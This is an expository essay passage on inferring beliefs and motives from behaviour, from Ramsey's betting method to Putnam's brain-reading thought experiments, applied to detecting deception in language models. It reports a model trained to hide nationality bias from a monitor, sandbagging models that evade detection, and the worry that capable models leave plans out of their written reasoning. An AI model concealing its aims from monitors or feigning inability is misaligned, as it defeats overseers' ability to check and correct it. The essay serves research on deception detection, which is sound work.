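If we need someone's desires to infer his beliefs, and his beliefs to infer his desires, we can try to infer both at once. In 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to do this with choices between bets. An experimenter first finds an event that the person considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. The experimenter then uses bets on that event to place prizes on a scale of value. A prize that the person likes exactly as much as an even chance of two others must lie halfway between them.

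Once the prizes have values, the person's bets reveal how strongly he believes something, such as that the green card is on the left. Suppose that he would get prize A if it is on the left and prize B if it isn't, and that he likes this bet exactly as much as receiving prize C for certain. His degree of belief is then

(value of C − value of B) / (value of A − value of B).

If the values of A, B and C are 10, 0 and 8, he gives the left side a probability of 8/10, or 80%. If he is instead one of Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly self-defeating subjects, all his values are reversed to −10, 0 and −8, but the probability is still −8/−10, or 80%. We can therefore use Ramsey's method to find his belief without knowing whether he pursues what he values or reliably avoids it.

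The method assumes that the subject's choices are consistent and that he cares only about the prizes. A feigner also cares about what the tester will infer from his bets. He can bet as if both sides were equally likely, and the method will then give his belief as 50%. He loses some prizes but may still gain overall if his compensation is large enough.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, used a similar idea to interpret what people say. We assume that most of what a stranger holds true really is true, then look for meanings that make it so. If a man calls grass red and blood green, he has probably swapped the words. This works well for an honest man with odd vocabulary, but it requires sentences the speaker holds true, and someone misreporting on purpose supplies sentences he thinks are false.

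David Lewis solved a related problem about definitions in 1972. Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* explains that Lewis defined mental states together, by the causes and effects that connect them. A definition of pain might describe three internal states. Bodily damage tends to cause the first, which tends to cause wincing and the other two. These two play the roles of a desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do it. A person is in pain if he has states that fit this pattern and is in the first. The definition never uses the words "desire" or "belief", so it avoids the circularity that troubled Chisholm. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the same method if they accept that dispositions have internal causes.

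Lewis's method shows how mental terms can be defined together, but a tester still has to find out which states a particular subject is in. Finding them is like solving simultaneous equations. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and a second equation may leave only one. Each new test adds an equation, but if the subject can change its aim between tests, each test also adds an unknown.

Chisholm gives an example of how much a tester would have to know. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had suggested that a man believes something if he would act in a way that satisfies his aims, provided the belief is true. Chisholm imagines people who went over Niagara Falls wanting to survive and believing, correctly, that the water below was deep. They died even though this belief was true, presumably because they were wrong about something else.

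### Changing the motive

Testers can also change what the subject wants and see whether its answers change, as in Bitterman's control by systematic variation. They don't always need to identify the subject's aim. If a man scores 50 out of 100 on the card test in three conditions and 90 in a fourth, he can tell the cards apart, whether he did better because of the money, boredom or some other motive.

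If he scores about 50 in all four, the conclusion depends on how a feigner would have behaved. Suppose the tester initially thinks the man is equally likely to be feigning or unable to see the difference. If a feigner has a 40% chance of giving himself away in each condition, independently of the others, his chance of getting through all four undetected is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Four scores near 50 then raise the probability that the man really can't see the difference from 50% to about 89%.

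But a feigner may decide in advance whether to keep up the act. If 40% of feigners give themselves away in every condition and 60% never do, the same four scores raise the probability only to about 63%. Repeating the test under more conditions would not raise it further, unless one of them could make some of that 60% give themselves away.

Experimenters who study animals have the advantage of knowing something about the animal's motives before the test begins. Blough only had to know that hungry pigeons act in ways that get them food, which he could confirm in tasks where they obviously saw the difference between the options. He didn't have to rule out the theoretical possibility that a hungry pigeon hates food and always does the opposite of what would satisfy it, because that pigeon would also peck the right key if it could see the light.

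The inference assumes that the pigeon behaves in the new task as it does elsewhere. That is reasonable for a pigeon, which doesn't know that anyone is measuring its eyesight. It is much less reasonable for a claimant, who may use his eyes normally except during the examination.

### Why a language model's motives are harder to know

Smith and colleagues describe desires, beliefs and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. With animals, we can usually guess the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We can then infer something about an animal's beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues think this works less well for language models, for three reasons.

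Nobody knows which drives a language model has, if any. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, but that doesn't mean the model wants to reduce them. Similarly, evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, even though the animals don't think about descendants.

A model's apparent beliefs change easily with the text it receives. A tester who describes a new situation to see how the model reacts may change its beliefs or lead it to role-play, and either can be hard to tell apart from a deliberate misreport.

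Finally, a model that only converses has no behaviour apart from what it says. We can catch a person in a lie when he claims that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it. If a model says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, neither statement is obviously the one it acts on. When a model writes code or uses other software, we have more opportunities to compare what it says with what it does.

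Testers of language models have some advantages too. They can run the same model thousands of times with slightly different instructions. Models also follow instructions fairly dependably, and this tendency may be their closest equivalent to the hunger that motivates animals in tests. But it is hard to rely on, because almost anything a tester writes can serve as an instruction, including a threat to punish high scores.

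Smith and colleagues think researchers can identify deliberate deception in intelligent animals and could in principle do so in AI systems. The difference between animals and models is less sharp than the triad suggests. Animals' drives are easier to guess, but experimenters still disagree about whether chimpanzees that mislead a competitor are thinking about what the competitor believes.

### Reading internal states

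Putnam thought scientists could find out what his super-super-spartans felt by examining their brains. He imagined that a characteristic electrical spike accompanies pain in ordinary people. Finding the same spike in super-super-spartans would not prove much, because almost anything could cause a spike and their brains might work differently.

Putnam then imagines that human brains give off "V-waves", which scientists can decode into English with a simple scheme. In ordinary people, the decoded sentences match what they are thinking. If the same scheme turns super-super-spartans' V-waves into sentences about unbearable pain, chance is no longer a serious explanation. He compares this to finding cadmium in the sun from the colours of its light. Nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check, but the inference fits everything else we know. He thinks scientists have to exclude reasonable alternatives,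 not every alternative someone could invent.

Even coherent sentences could mislead. In Putnam's last example, scientists discover "W-waves" that come only from super-super-spartans. The W-waves decode into boasts that the V-waves are a trick and that there was never any pain. Scientists would then have to reconsider what the V-waves showed.

Researchers want to examine language models in a similar way. A *deception detector* is a method for telling when a model is being deliberately deceptive, often using a probe like those in the auditing game. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they already know to be deceptive or honest. But labelling an example as deceptive requires claims about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, so researchers checking the detector face the same problem it was meant to solve.

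Smith and colleagues show how uncertain such labels can be. MASK, a widely used collection of honesty tests, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents. The model learns of a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, though Gemini may only have been writing fiction.

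Smith and colleagues asked models whether they were likely to meet such instructions in real use. Most models found most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than a set of real instructions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious. When they asked more neutrally who had probably written the instructions, Gemini often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

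Training can produce equally ambiguous cases. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for summarising loan applications in a way that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned to conceal the bias or had only acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

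Suppose researchers train a probe on 100 lies told in role-play and 100 ordinary truthful answers, and it sorts new examples of both almost perfectly. It may have learned to detect deception, but a probe that had learned only to detect fiction would do just as well.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem:

- **Detecting known falsehoods.** Researchers can look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reasons for making them. They then don't have to know its aims, but they still have to know its beliefs.
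- **Reading written reasoning.** A model that writes out a plan to deceive usually provides a clear label. But a detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise only the wording of the plan, and models that deceive without writing anything down would count as honest.
- **Training in a belief.** Researchers can fine-tune a model on invented documents until it seems to believe them. This sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims, so they have to check what it believes anyway.
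- **Studying real tasks.** A model that takes actions can contradict its own statements more clearly, but its behaviour usually has more possible explanations too.

With luck, a detector trained on simple cases may also work on more serious ones, but only if the cases have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues draw a comparison with a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can notice the pattern, but the program may contain nothing that corresponds to it, because each move comes from a separate search through possible positions.

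Recent evidence is mixed. The deception probes in the auditing game pointed to a real sandbagger, but they also reacted to double negatives. Le and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that a detector built on models told to fail would probably miss models fine-tuned to fail.

Putnam gives the strongest answer to the labelling problem. A detailed, coherent set of readings that keeps yielding correct predictions has far fewer possible explanations than a single reading may have. Suppose a method decoded a model's internal states into specific plans, such as deleting a certain file after the next test, and the model then carried out those plans in many new situations. Researchers could trust the method even if they had been unsure about some of the examples they used to develop it.

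Today's probes don't provide evidence of this kind. Most give only a score, which is more like Putnam's spike than his V-waves. A score can have many causes, as the double negatives showed. Written reasoning is detailed and often predicts what a model will do, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and a more capable model might learn to leave its plans out. Putnam could also rely on super-super-spartans having human brains and on ordinary people reporting their thoughts honestly. Researchers have no language models whose honesty they can take for granted.

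Researchers can more easily check a method if it only needs to show what a model can tell apart. They can test it on password-locked models, whose hidden knowledge they have already confirmed, without deciding whether those models are trying to deceive anyone.
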